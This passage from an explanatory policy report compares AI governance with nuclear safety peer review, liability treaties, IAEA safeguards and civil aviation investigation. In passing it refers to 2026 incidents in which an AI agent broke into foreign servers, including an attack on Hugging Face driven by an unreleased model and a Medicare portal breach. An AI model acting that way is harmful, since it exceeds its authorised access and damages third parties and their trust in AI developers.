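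Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), explains how these reviews put pressure on weak operators. A visiting team, including staff from other companies, spends about two weeks at a plant and writes a confidential report. INPO also grades the plant, and INPO's head reveals the grades at a yearly meeting of the companies' chief executives, which embarrasses those with poor grades in front of the people whose business they put at risk. The industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. If none of this works, INPO can take its concerns directly to the company's board. In 1987 the federal regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after operators had slept on duty. INPO, which had criticised the plant for years, then told the owner's board that the problem lay with senior management, and the company's president resigned soon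 afterwards.

Peer pressure at Peach Bottom succeeded only after the regulator had closed the plant. American reactors have become much more reliable since 1979, but the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement is due to INPO. The government values INPO enough to have involved it in preparing the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) for the Vienna meeting.

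After Chernobyl, operators from around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) on the same model. WANO has less leverage than INPO over a company that ignores its reviewers, because its members have different regulators and do not all share one insurer. It also keeps its reviews confidential, which encourages frankness but prevents outsiders from checking how much weak operators improve.

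### Fukushima and the amendment that failed

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Three reactors melted down and more than 160,000 people fled. Japan was a party to all three treaties, and the plant's operator, TEPCO, belonged to WANO. The duty to warn worked fairly well. Japan was in contact with the IAEA from the first day, although South Korea complained in April that it had received no proper warning before TEPCO released contaminated water into the sea.

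Prevention had failed well before that. TEPCO had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, but it had not acted on this, and the plant was prepared for only 5.7 metres. Japan's safety regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, despite the Convention's rule on separating regulation from promotion, and four review meetings had not changed this. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" in Japan's system. A review based on a government's own report is unlikely to uncover what officials or companies prefer not to know. WANO's reviews were unlikely to help either, because at that time they examined how staff ran a plant and largely ignored its design.

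In December 2013 Switzerland proposed a binding amendment to the Convention. It would have required new plants to be designed to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate land for a long time. Existing plants would have had to pursue the same objectives. The United States and Russia opposed the amendment, according to Reuters' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*. The United States generated the most nuclear power and Russia exported the most reactors, according to Swissinfo, so both had a lot to lose from expensive upgrades. elEconomista's *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step* also reports objections about national sovereignty, and The Japan Times' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (2015) reports objections about slow ratification by parliaments.

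A two-thirds majority could have adopted the amendment, but the parties chose to proceed by consensus and adopted the Vienna Declaration instead on 9 February 2015. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) contains both texts. The amendment said that its objectives "shall also be applied to existing plants". Under the Declaration, owners of existing plants make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements, and the principles guide governments "as appropriate".

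ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety* presents this as a success, though ENSI is the Swiss regulator and had reason to describe it favourably. Its view has some merit. An amendment binds only the states that ratify it, so one passed over American and Russian objections would not have bound the countries that mattered most. And since the Convention has no penalties, an amendment and a declaration would both have depended on the same peer review. The amendment would mainly have given national regulators and courts a firmer legal basis for ordering upgrades.

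### Who pays the victims

Treaties on compensation are older than Chernobyl. The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 share the same basic rules:

- The operator of the reactor is liable even if it was not at fault (strict liability).
- Nobody else is liable, so victims know whom to sue (channelling).
- The operator must carry insurance.
- The courts of one country, usually the one where the accident happened, hear all the claims.
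- Claims expire after a fixed period.

According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, the current Paris system provides at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, another €500 million from the operator's state and €300 million from the member states jointly, for a total of €1.5 billion. Compensation for Fukushima has passed 10 trillion yen, roughly forty times as much.

None of this helped farmers outside the Soviet Union in 1986, because the Soviet Union had joined neither convention. Their governments could have claimed under customary law, but they would have had to show that the Soviet Union had broken a duty of care, and it was unsettled what that duty required. No court had jurisdiction without Soviet consent. Soviet officials also maintained that foreign governments had overreacted. Several governments reserved the right to claim, but none made a claim. Some had reactors and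 may not have wanted to set a precedent. West Germany and Britain compensated their own farmers instead.

Soviet membership of the Vienna Convention would have helped foreign victims only a little. The convention allowed a state to cap an operator's liability at $5 million in gold at the 1963 price, which was worth roughly $50 million in 1986. Foreign victims would have had to share this sum with the far more numerous Soviet victims and claim it in a Soviet court.

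Recent work on AI borrows from these treaties. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* suggests combining strict liability, channelling, compensation funds and risk-sharing between countries, but deliberately does not design a scheme. Channelling is the hardest part to transfer. A reactor has one operator, while a company in Southeast Asia might build a medical chatbot on an American developer's model, and either company could have caused a fatal error. A small company could not pay for a disaster, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot control what others do with it. The paper also warns that if governments back such a scheme, the public will bear the losses while companies keep the profits.

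Kierans and colleagues propose a version of the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps liability for nuclear accidents. A federal body would certify AI developers that document their safety practices thoroughly, and certified developers would have their liability capped. They acknowledge that a cap does not reduce the harm itself. It may also weaken the incentive to prevent that harm. Suppose an accident that would cost $100 billion has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and a precaution costing $5 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution would save the world an expected $50 million a year. With liability capped at $1 billion, it would save the developer only $500,000 a year, so a developer that considers only its own costs would not take it. The same is true without a cap if the developer has only $1 billion to lose. Compensation rules can therefore help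 victims of moderate accidents and encourage care, but preventing a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company requires other rules.

Under strict liability, Australia would not have had to prove that anyone was negligent over the Medicare portal. But if a treaty had copied the nuclear rule on which country's courts hear claims, Australia might have had to go to an American court to recover what it spent on the investigation.

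### How far the comparison holds for AI

Sweden learned of the accident without Soviet cooperation because instruments can detect fallout in any country it reaches. When an AI agent breaks into a foreign server, the only alarm it might set off is the victim's own. Hugging Face had such an alarm, but Services Australia did not.

The same duty to notify works better when accidents are hard to hide. Suppose that admitting an accident does 10 units of damage to a government's or company's reputation, while being caught hiding one does 30. If exposure is nearly certain, as with a large radioactive plume, admitting the accident does less damage. If the chance of exposure is one in five, hiding it does 6 units of damage on average, so concealment becomes tempting. The Soviet Union tried to conceal the Chernobyl accident even though the attempt was almost bound to fail. An AI treaty between states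 would also need national laws requiring developers to report to their governments, and some way to check the developers' records.

Reactors run for forty years or more, so reviewers who return every three years find much the same plant, but AI developers release new models every few months. An unreleased model drove most of the attack on Hugging Face, and a report written every three years might never have mentioned it. New technology causes difficulty even in nuclear power. The parties to the Convention still have to discuss which types of new reactor it should cover, and their next review meeting is not until April 2029.

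AI companies share a reputation to some extent. Anthropic answered questions at the Sydney hearing about a breach that OpenAI had caused. Each company therefore has a reason to want the others to be careful, and INPO was built on the same incentive. But most American electricity companies in 1979 had regional monopolies, so one could show another how it ran its control room without losing customers. AI developers compete for customers and for a small pool of researchers, and details of a failure may reveal how an unreleased model works. An INPO for AI could still exchange accounts of accidents and methods of containment. To make a weak developer improve, it would probably also need the backing that INPO had from a regulator able to stop operations and an insurer that charged more for bad practice.

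### Whether accidents lead to treaties

Some people who work on AI policy expect a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to frighten governments but not to ruin the world, to bring about an international agreement. Chernobyl is their best example. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics, tested this idea on several past crises:

| Event | International result |
|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No treaty; voluntary IAEA safety reviews from 1982 |
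| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two treaties within five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | A non-binding action plan |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Pandemic Agreement, 2025, without the United States |

The newsletter concludes that a crisis is more likely to lead to a treaty if five things are already in place: a capable institution, a clear cause, harm in several countries, governments whose interests align, and a solution that is ready to use. Chernobyl had all five. The Soviet Union was already a member of the IAEA, which had published non-binding guidelines on notification and assistance in the two years before the accident, so the drafters had existing texts to work from. In the ozone case, scientists had warned of the danger in 1974, and the chemical company DuPont had found profitable substitutes for the harmful gases by the time governments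 acted.

The newsletter drew its conditions from the same few famous cases it uses to illustrate them, so they cannot give the probability that an accident will lead to a treaty. It describes them as a rough map rather than a predictive model. Governments can also agree treaties without an accident, as they did with the Antarctic and Outer Space treaties. Still, the table shows that a severe accident does not always produce a treaty. Fukushima did not, even though it received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl and the IAEA was there to act. Most of its fallout blew out over the Pacific, and two major powers did not want stricter rules.

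How much a treaty demands also affects how easily governments agree to it. The promises they made within five months of Chernobyl required almost nothing of them until the next accident. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which deals with how countries run their plants, was adopted eight years after Chernobyl, and the attempt to make owners upgrade old reactors failed. If AI follows the same pattern, an accident would more easily lead to a duty to report than to a limit on what companies may build.

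The incidents of summer 2026 look more like Three Mile Island than Chernobyl. They caused alarm but little damage, and no international body for AI had the IAEA's standing. The main legal response so far has been national, in Australia, though the United States and China have also announced a channel for AI incidents. Three Mile Island produced no treaty, but it led the US nuclear industry to create INPO. When operators decided after Chernobyl, seven years later, that they needed a worldwide body, they could use INPO as a model.

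## Nuclear inspections: how the IAEA checks that material is not diverted

The Convention on Nuclear Safety relies on governments to report on themselves. States have accepted foreign inspectors for a different purpose, to check that nobody is secretly turning nuclear material from power stations and laboratories into bombs. The IAEA carries out these checks, known as safeguards, and several well-known proposals for governing AI use them as a model.

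### The Baruch Plan and the treaty that came later

In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a group of American officials and scientists working under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspectors could not reliably police national nuclear industries, because the same plants can supply reactors and bombs. They proposed that an international body should own and run all the dangerous activities, such as uranium enrichment. A country that built its own enrichment plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The group wanted "early, unambiguous and reliable signals" that a nation was moving towards atomic war, as quoted in an IAEA booklet.

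Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June 1946. In his version, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned and existing stocks destroyed first. Under Baruch's plan, it would have had to open its territory and stop its own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. It refused, the UN never adopted the plan, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

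*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Another also blames the plan's failure on growing Cold War tensions, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics.

By the mid-1960s five countries had nuclear weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to stop more from acquiring them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), concluded in 1968 and in force since 1970, all other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civil nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith. Article III allows members to export nuclear material and processing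 equipment to the non-nuclear members only if safeguards will apply to the material.

The treaty requires far less of the five nuclear-weapon states than the Baruch Plan would have. IAEA inspectors do not check these states' weapons and see only the civil plants that each state offers for inspection. This made the treaty easier to agree on. Muller (1990), in *The Non-Proliferation Treaty*, counted 141 parties and called it the most widely adhered-to arms control agreement up to then. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons.

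### How a check works

1. Declaration. The state tells the IAEA what nuclear material it holds and where, and describes the layout of each plant and how material moves through it. Under the rules summarised in the IAEA's glossary, it must send preliminary information about a new plant as soon as it decides to build one.
2. Material accounting. The operator adds what has come in to the opening stock, subtracts what has gone out, and compares the result with what it finds when it measures its stock. Any gap is "material unaccounted for".
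3. Seals and cameras. Inspectors seal tanks and containers and install cameras at places such as the pools that hold spent fuel. They can then tell whether anyone has moved material between their visits.
4. Inspection. Inspectors compare the records with the plant, count items and take their own measurements.
5. Report. If the state cannot explain a serious problem, the IAEA's director general takes it to the Board of Governors, which consists of 35 member states. The Board decides whether the state has broken its obligations and, if so, reports it to the UN Security Council. The IAEA has no real power to punish anyone. The Security Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

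A cheating state would try to defeat several of these steps at once. The IAEA's glossary lists falsified records, tampering with cameras, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another plant during an inspection as ways to hide diversion. The inspection measures therefore have to back one another up. For example, measuring radiation would reveal a dummy assembly that an inspector might miss by counting alone.

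### How much material, and how soon

The model agreement for NPT members, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, gives the aim of safeguards as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". A significant quantity is roughly the amount that could be enough to make a bomb. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and the IAEA sets the significant quantity at 8 kg, which allows for losses during manufacture.

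"Timely" depends on the breakout time, which is the time from the start of a violation to the point at which it yields the forbidden result. The table sets the IAEA's estimates of how long it takes to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb beside the detection goals given by Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
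|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or another pure compound | The same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in spent fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and uranium counts as highly enriched if at least 20% of it is uranium-235.

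For the most dangerous materials, the IAEA's target time for detecting a diversion is longer than the time it takes to make bomb parts from them. A state that had prepared everything in advance could finish the parts before the diversion was detected, although it would still have to assemble the bomb.

### The limits of accounting

Accounting works well for things that inspectors can count, such as fuel assemblies, but much less well at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel in acid and extracts the plutonium. A plant that handles 800 tonnes of fuel a year, containing about 0.9% plutonium, processes some 7,200 kg of plutonium annually. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1%, the accounts will often be off by 72 kg, or nine significant quantities, even when nobody has taken anything.

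The inspectors must decide how large a shortfall should set off an alarm. If they will accept a false alarm rate of 5%, meaning an alarm in one honest year out of twenty, they have to set the threshold at 1.645 times the typical error, or about 118 kg. But if someone takes exactly 118 kg, the alarm sounds only half the time, because the measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the loss must exceed the threshold by another 1.645 times the error:

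(1.645 + 1.645) × 72 kg = 3.29 × 72 kg ≈ 237 kg

That is about 30 significant quantities. If someone took enough plutonium for one bomb, the alarm would go off about 6% of the time, only slightly more often than when nothing is missing.

Marvin Miller of MIT published almost the same result in 1990. Lyman reports that Miller applied this formula to the 800-tonne plant Japan was planning at Rokkasho and got 246 kg. With a 1% error, that corresponds to fuel containing slightly more plutonium, about 0.93%. Miller wrote his paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, which campaigned against the civil use of plutonium, and Lyman worked for another group critical of the nuclear industry. But the 1% error figure came from the IAEA, which still used it in 2001.

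The IAEA's outside advisers recommended a detection probability of 90–95% with a false alarm rate below 5%. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) reports that the agency acknowledged it could not achieve this for a single significant quantity and adopted a weaker goal based on what its instruments could detect.

More frequent stocktaking would help, as Miller also noticed, because the error grows with the amount processed between inventories. The plant processes only about 138 kg in a week, so inspectors could detect a loss of 4.6 kg with the same confidence. But cleaning out a large plant and measuring everything in it takes about a week, so a plant that did this every week would have no time left for production. The alternative is to estimate the material in the pipes and tanks while the plant is running, which is less accurate.

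Lyman's paper describes two cases. At a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, plutonium dust stuck to the equipment, and by 1994 some 69 kg was unaccounted for. The operator refused to cut the equipment open until the Nuclear Control Institute made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and had reduced the gap to less than 10 kg by November 1996. The operator of the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain had described its running estimates as fully operational, but a pipe there leaked for eight months before anyone noticed. The lost liquid contained about 190 kg of plutonium. Accounting staff found the first sign of the leak before any safety instrument did. No plutonium turned out to have been stolen in either case, but for a long time the accounting records would not have been enough to rule out theft.

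Inspectors make theft harder than these figures suggest. A thief who can hide a loss in the accounts must still get the plutonium out of the building. Operators have begun to seal tanks of dissolved plutonium, and cameras record the spent fuel as it enters the process. Kuperman and colleagues consider these measures useful but no substitute for better accounting, since cameras and seals cannot cover the many pipes, valves and pumps in between. No single figure describes how much the measures raise the probability of detection, because that depends on the thief's route.

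The measures also depend on a degree of cooperation that a country that wanted a bomb would not give. Lyman quotes members of the team that designed the safeguards at Rokkasho, who said the most important factor in their success was "open and full cooperation" between the IAEA, Japan and the operator.

### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found nothing wrong. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large undeclared programme to enrich uranium for a bomb, some of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The accounts of Iraq's declared material had not revealed it. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), written for the US Congress,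 found that checks on known material and plants had dealt with only part of the problem, and probably not the most important part.

In North Korea, the inspectors did find evidence of a false declaration. The government told them in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Chemical analysis of the inspectors' samples indicated several operations over a number of years, so North Korea probably had more plutonium than it had declared. American satellite photographs also showed two sites that looked like hidden waste stores. The IAEA demanded access to them in February 1993, but North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which urged it to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea froze its plutonium production under a 1994 deal with the United States, but the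 deal collapsed. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

No other country has joined the NPT as a non-nuclear state and gone on to build a bomb. The treaty is part of the reason, but many members never wanted a bomb, and others had allies who protected them.

### The Additional Protocol

After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons work in 1991, the IAEA needed a way to look for activities that a state had not declared. In 1997 it introduced the Additional Protocol, which each state can choose to accept on top of its existing safeguards agreement. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, nuclear research and the manufacture of centrifuges. Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice and take samples to look for traces of undeclared work.

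According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 states had such a protocol in force alongside a full safeguards agreement at the end of 2024. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61, it concluded this only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether anything was undeclared. For states without a protocol, it can reach only the narrower conclusion. After more than 25 years, the IAEA gives the full assurance for fewer than half of the world's states.

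Even that assurance has limits. Lyman reports that the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that the protocol would not let the agency discover every hidden activity. Once the agency has given a state the full assurance, it inspects the state's declared plants less intensively, which saves money and rewards states that accept the protocol. Kuperman and colleagues object that this reduction assumes the IAEA can find any secret plant to which a state might send diverted material.

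States can also have honest reasons for keeping inspectors out. When inspectors arrived at Brazil's enrichment plant at Resende in 2004, Brazil had put large parts of it behind walls and coverings to protect its technology. The two sides agreed on terms for a visit later that year.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran was among the most closely inspected countries in the world until June 2025, when the IAEA was inspecting it almost daily. Tabnak's *Text of Rafael Grossi's Report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council* (2026), a Persian version of an IAEA report, describes what happened next. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing, since 2019, to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several sites. The next day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew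 its inspectors for their safety. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November.

A second war began on 28 February 2026. In September 2026, inspectors entered the Bushehr power station but no other nuclear facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That month the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

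On 13 November the IAEA reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. It cannot verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran had enriched this stock to 60%, so it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of such material within a month, but by the time of the report it had lacked access for 17 months. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 and the IAEA has never inspected. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground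 uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

None of this proves that Iran is building a bomb. Iran denies wanting one, and some of the uranium may be under rubble. Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it, and it accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. The IAEA replies that a safeguards agreement cannot be suspended. Whoever is right, a state that declares its nuclear plants also creates a list of targets, and other governments will have noticed that Iran's declared plants were attacked.

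### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for the most advanced AI. This body would cover projects above some threshold of capability or resources such as compute, and could inspect systems, restrict how companies used them and require audits. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the following month that he favoured the idea of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one.

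Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University developed the idea in more detail in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Like the IAEA, his proposed agency would both spread the benefits of the technology and inspect it. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on Article III of the NPT, members could not export large quantities of the best AI chips to countries that failed to meet the agency's standards.

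The comparison is strongest for chips. Belfield points out that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear exporters' control list, whereas many of the steps in making advanced AI chips are each done by only one to three companies. All of those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea. The best chips made up roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so controls could leave ordinary electronics alone. Stockpiling them would help a country only briefly, because newer chips soon outperform them. Chips are also easier to count than dissolved plutonium because they are separate items and do not stick to the inside of a pipe. An inspector in a data centre would therefore not have to account for a discrepancy equivalent to 72 kg of plutonium a year.

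Inspectors would learn less from counting chips than from counting nuclear material. Plutonium missing from a plant is a reason for alarm wherever it has gone. But a chip can be used in a forbidden training run without leaving its rack, then used to forecast the weather the following week. Inspectors would have to check what the chips were computing as well as where they were.

Accounting cannot detect the theft of a trained model. It works for plutonium because whatever entered the plant must either have left or still be there, so a theft leaves a shortfall. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so an auditor would find nothing missing. A thief with enough chips to run the copy also needs no time to convert it into something useful. Hatz reports that some supporters of chip controls concede that published models could undermine the controls and have no direct nuclear equivalent.

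AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) goes further and argues that AI has no input that governments can reliably keep from others. It cites reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips to China and predicts that Chinese firms will learn to make their own. Better algorithms also let developers do more with each chip.

Smuggling and better algorithms matter more together than either does alone. By the earlier estimate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take one chip about 3,200 years, so a smuggler with 100 chips would need 32 years. A few leaks do little harm at first. But if better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after five years the same 100 chips can produce it in one year. A significant quantity of plutonium, by contrast, depends on physics and does not shrink with better methods. So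 limits on chips can delay the spread of a dangerous ability, perhaps by years, but probably cannot prevent it as limits on plutonium might. Belfield accepts that his scheme would be much less attractive if better algorithms removed the need for huge training runs.

AI Frontiers also argues that even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. If so, no amount of compute is a natural threshold in the way that 8 kg of plutonium is, and governments would have to negotiate one and keep revising it. The article concedes that superintelligence might change this, but considers the concept unproven.

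The NPT is a politically awkward model because it exempts the countries with the most dangerous technology. If an AI treaty copied that exemption, inspectors would visit everyone except the United States and China, where nearly all frontier AI is made. Without the exemption, both countries would have to accept much of what the Soviet Union rejected in 1946. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies, without China, is more likely. China would then have a reason to see the agency as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. Belfield responds that the United States already restricts chip exports to China, and that his agreement would at least offer a way to get the restrictions relaxed.

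Soon after Altman and Guterres spoke, Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) objected to the whole comparison, arguing that the technologies are very different and that talk of existential threats was distorting the debate about regulation. Belfield replies that training a frontier model takes enormous, visible equipment, even if the finished model is only software, and that most assessments judge the IAEA a success. The equipment argument is a good one for training, but it does not cover copies of the finished model.

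Hatz takes a middle position. She finds that many authors use nuclear history for purposes that do not require AI to resemble uranium, such as learning why the Baruch Plan failed. One study she reviews argues that checks on AI could become about as manageable as nuclear ones if they focused on hardware and governments developed the methods in advance. But her review covers only works that set out to learn from the nuclear case, so it cannot show how many experts find the comparison useless.

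AI Frontiers favors building on bodies that set standards for widely used technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. It warns that work on an IAEA for AI would take time away from this. But common standards do not reveal whether a country is secretly breaking them, so a government that feared a rival's secret project would still want inspectors.

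## Civil aviation: certification, accident investigation and access to airspace

AI Frontiers prefers the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to the IAEA as a model. ICAO deals with cases such as an airliner that is designed in the United States, flies for an Ethiopian airline and lands in Kenya, which cannot check the design, the maintenance and the pilots' training for itself. ICAO does not look for secret programmes, because airlines have no reason to hide their flights.

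The system has a good safety record. ICAO reported in July 2026 that large airliners on scheduled services made 38 million flights in 2025 and had four fatal accidents, about one for every 9.5 million flights. Deaths still rose from 296 to 387, because 260 people died in a single accident. Better engines and navigation explain part of this record, so the figures don't show how much the international rules contribute.

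### Standards, certificates and audits

The Chicago Convention of 1944 recognises each state's sovereignty over the airspace above it, so a foreign airline needs permission to run scheduled flights there. The convention also created ICAO, now a UN agency with 193 member states, to write common standards. According to ICAO's *Annex 13* (2010), a state that cannot meet a standard may keep its own rules but must tell ICAO how they differ, and states need only try to follow the "recommended practices" that accompany the standards.

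ICAO does not approve aircraft or license pilots. National authorities do this, and they rely heavily on one another:

1. The regulator in the manufacturer's home country examines the design of a new type of aircraft and issues a type certificate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this for Boeing. For Airbus, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does it.
2. Other regulators validate the type certificate. They examine selected questions themselves and otherwise accept the home regulator's work.
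3. The country that registers an individual aircraft certifies that it is fit to fly. Other members of the convention must recognise this certificate if the requirements behind it meet ICAO's minimum standards.
4. ICAO audits the national authorities to see whether they have the laws, inspectors and expertise they need.

The average audit score reached 69% in 2025. The biggest weaknesses were shortages of qualified staff, too little continuing inspection, and problems that authorities had identified but not resolved. A certificate from an ICAO member is therefore not strong evidence by itself that someone competent has checked the aircraft.

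### Access to airspace as a sanction

ICAO cannot punish a state that fails an audit, so the pressure to comply comes from the countries that its airlines want to fly to. The FAA rates foreign regulators Category 1 if their oversight meets ICAO standards and Category 2 if it does not, as described in its *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022). When the FAA put Mexico in Category 2 in 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but not add any, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment*. American airlines also had to stop selling seats on Mexican flights under their own names.

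A poor rating can last for years. ICAO's auditors found a significant safety concern in Thailand in 2015, and the FAA downgraded the country the same year. Thailand resolved ICAO's concern in 2017, but the FAA did not restore the top rating until April 2025, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). Until then, Thai airlines could not open or expand services to the United States.

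The European Union goes further. Since 2006 it has published a list of airlines banned from its airspace, and it can ban all of a country's airlines if it does not trust the country's regulator. It banned every Indonesian airline in 2007 after a series of crashes, readmitted the national carrier, Garuda, in 2009, and lifted the last of the bans in 2018. Under both systems, a careful airline can lose business because its government's inspections are poor, so it has a reason to press for better ones.

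The United States or the EU can protect its passengers by restricting access to its airports, and no other country has to agree. By contrast, when the IAEA reports a state to the Security Council, one veto can prevent sanctions. Restricting airport access has little effect on a country that already lacks it. The FAA downgraded Russia's air safety rating in April 2022, but the United States had closed its airspace to Russian aircraft the month before, after the invasion of Ukraine.

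### Learning from crashes and near misses

Under ICAO's *Annex 13* (2020), the state where an accident happens leads the investigation. It must promptly notify the state that registered the aircraft and the states responsible for its operator, designer and manufacturer. Each may send a representative, with advisers from the airline or manufacturer, who can examine the wreckage and see all the relevant evidence. A state may not delay its notification because its information is incomplete. OpenAI's Jason Kwon said his company had learned the same lesson from the Medicare breach.

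The investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents. The investigators must be independent of the aviation regulator, whose own mistakes may have contributed to the crash, and they must work separately from any court case about blame. The state must also keep witness statements and cockpit recordings out of other proceedings, because pilots who expect prosecutors to read their statements have a reason to say less. A designated authority can make an exception if it decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm to future investigations. Prosecutors can still gather their own evidence, so these rules do not give anyone immunity.

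According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the investigating state must send ICAO a preliminary report within 30 days and should publish a final report within twelve months if possible. But IATA, the airlines' trade association, found that only 57% of 269 accidents between 2018 and 2023 had led to a final report. IFALPA's *Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026) cites a later figure of 63% for 2019–2023. FlightGlobal lists the 2022 China Eastern crash, which killed 132 people, among the accidents without a final report. ICAO does not normally take part in investigations, so it can't produce the missing reports itself.

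Airlines and regulators also learn from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had descended too early because they misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. In 1976 the United States set up a confidential reporting system to pass on such warnings. Pilots and controllers send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. In 2001 ICAO added provisions on voluntary, non-punitive reporting to Annex 13.

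If rules like aviation's had covered AI in 2026, Australia would have led the investigation of the Medicare breach and could have required the United States to hand over relevant information. The United States could have sent a representative, with OpenAI staff as advisers. METR's investigators, by contrast, depended on OpenAI for their data. Other developers running similar tests might also have learned of OpenAI's 5 July alarm through a confidential reporting system.

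### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing another 157 people.

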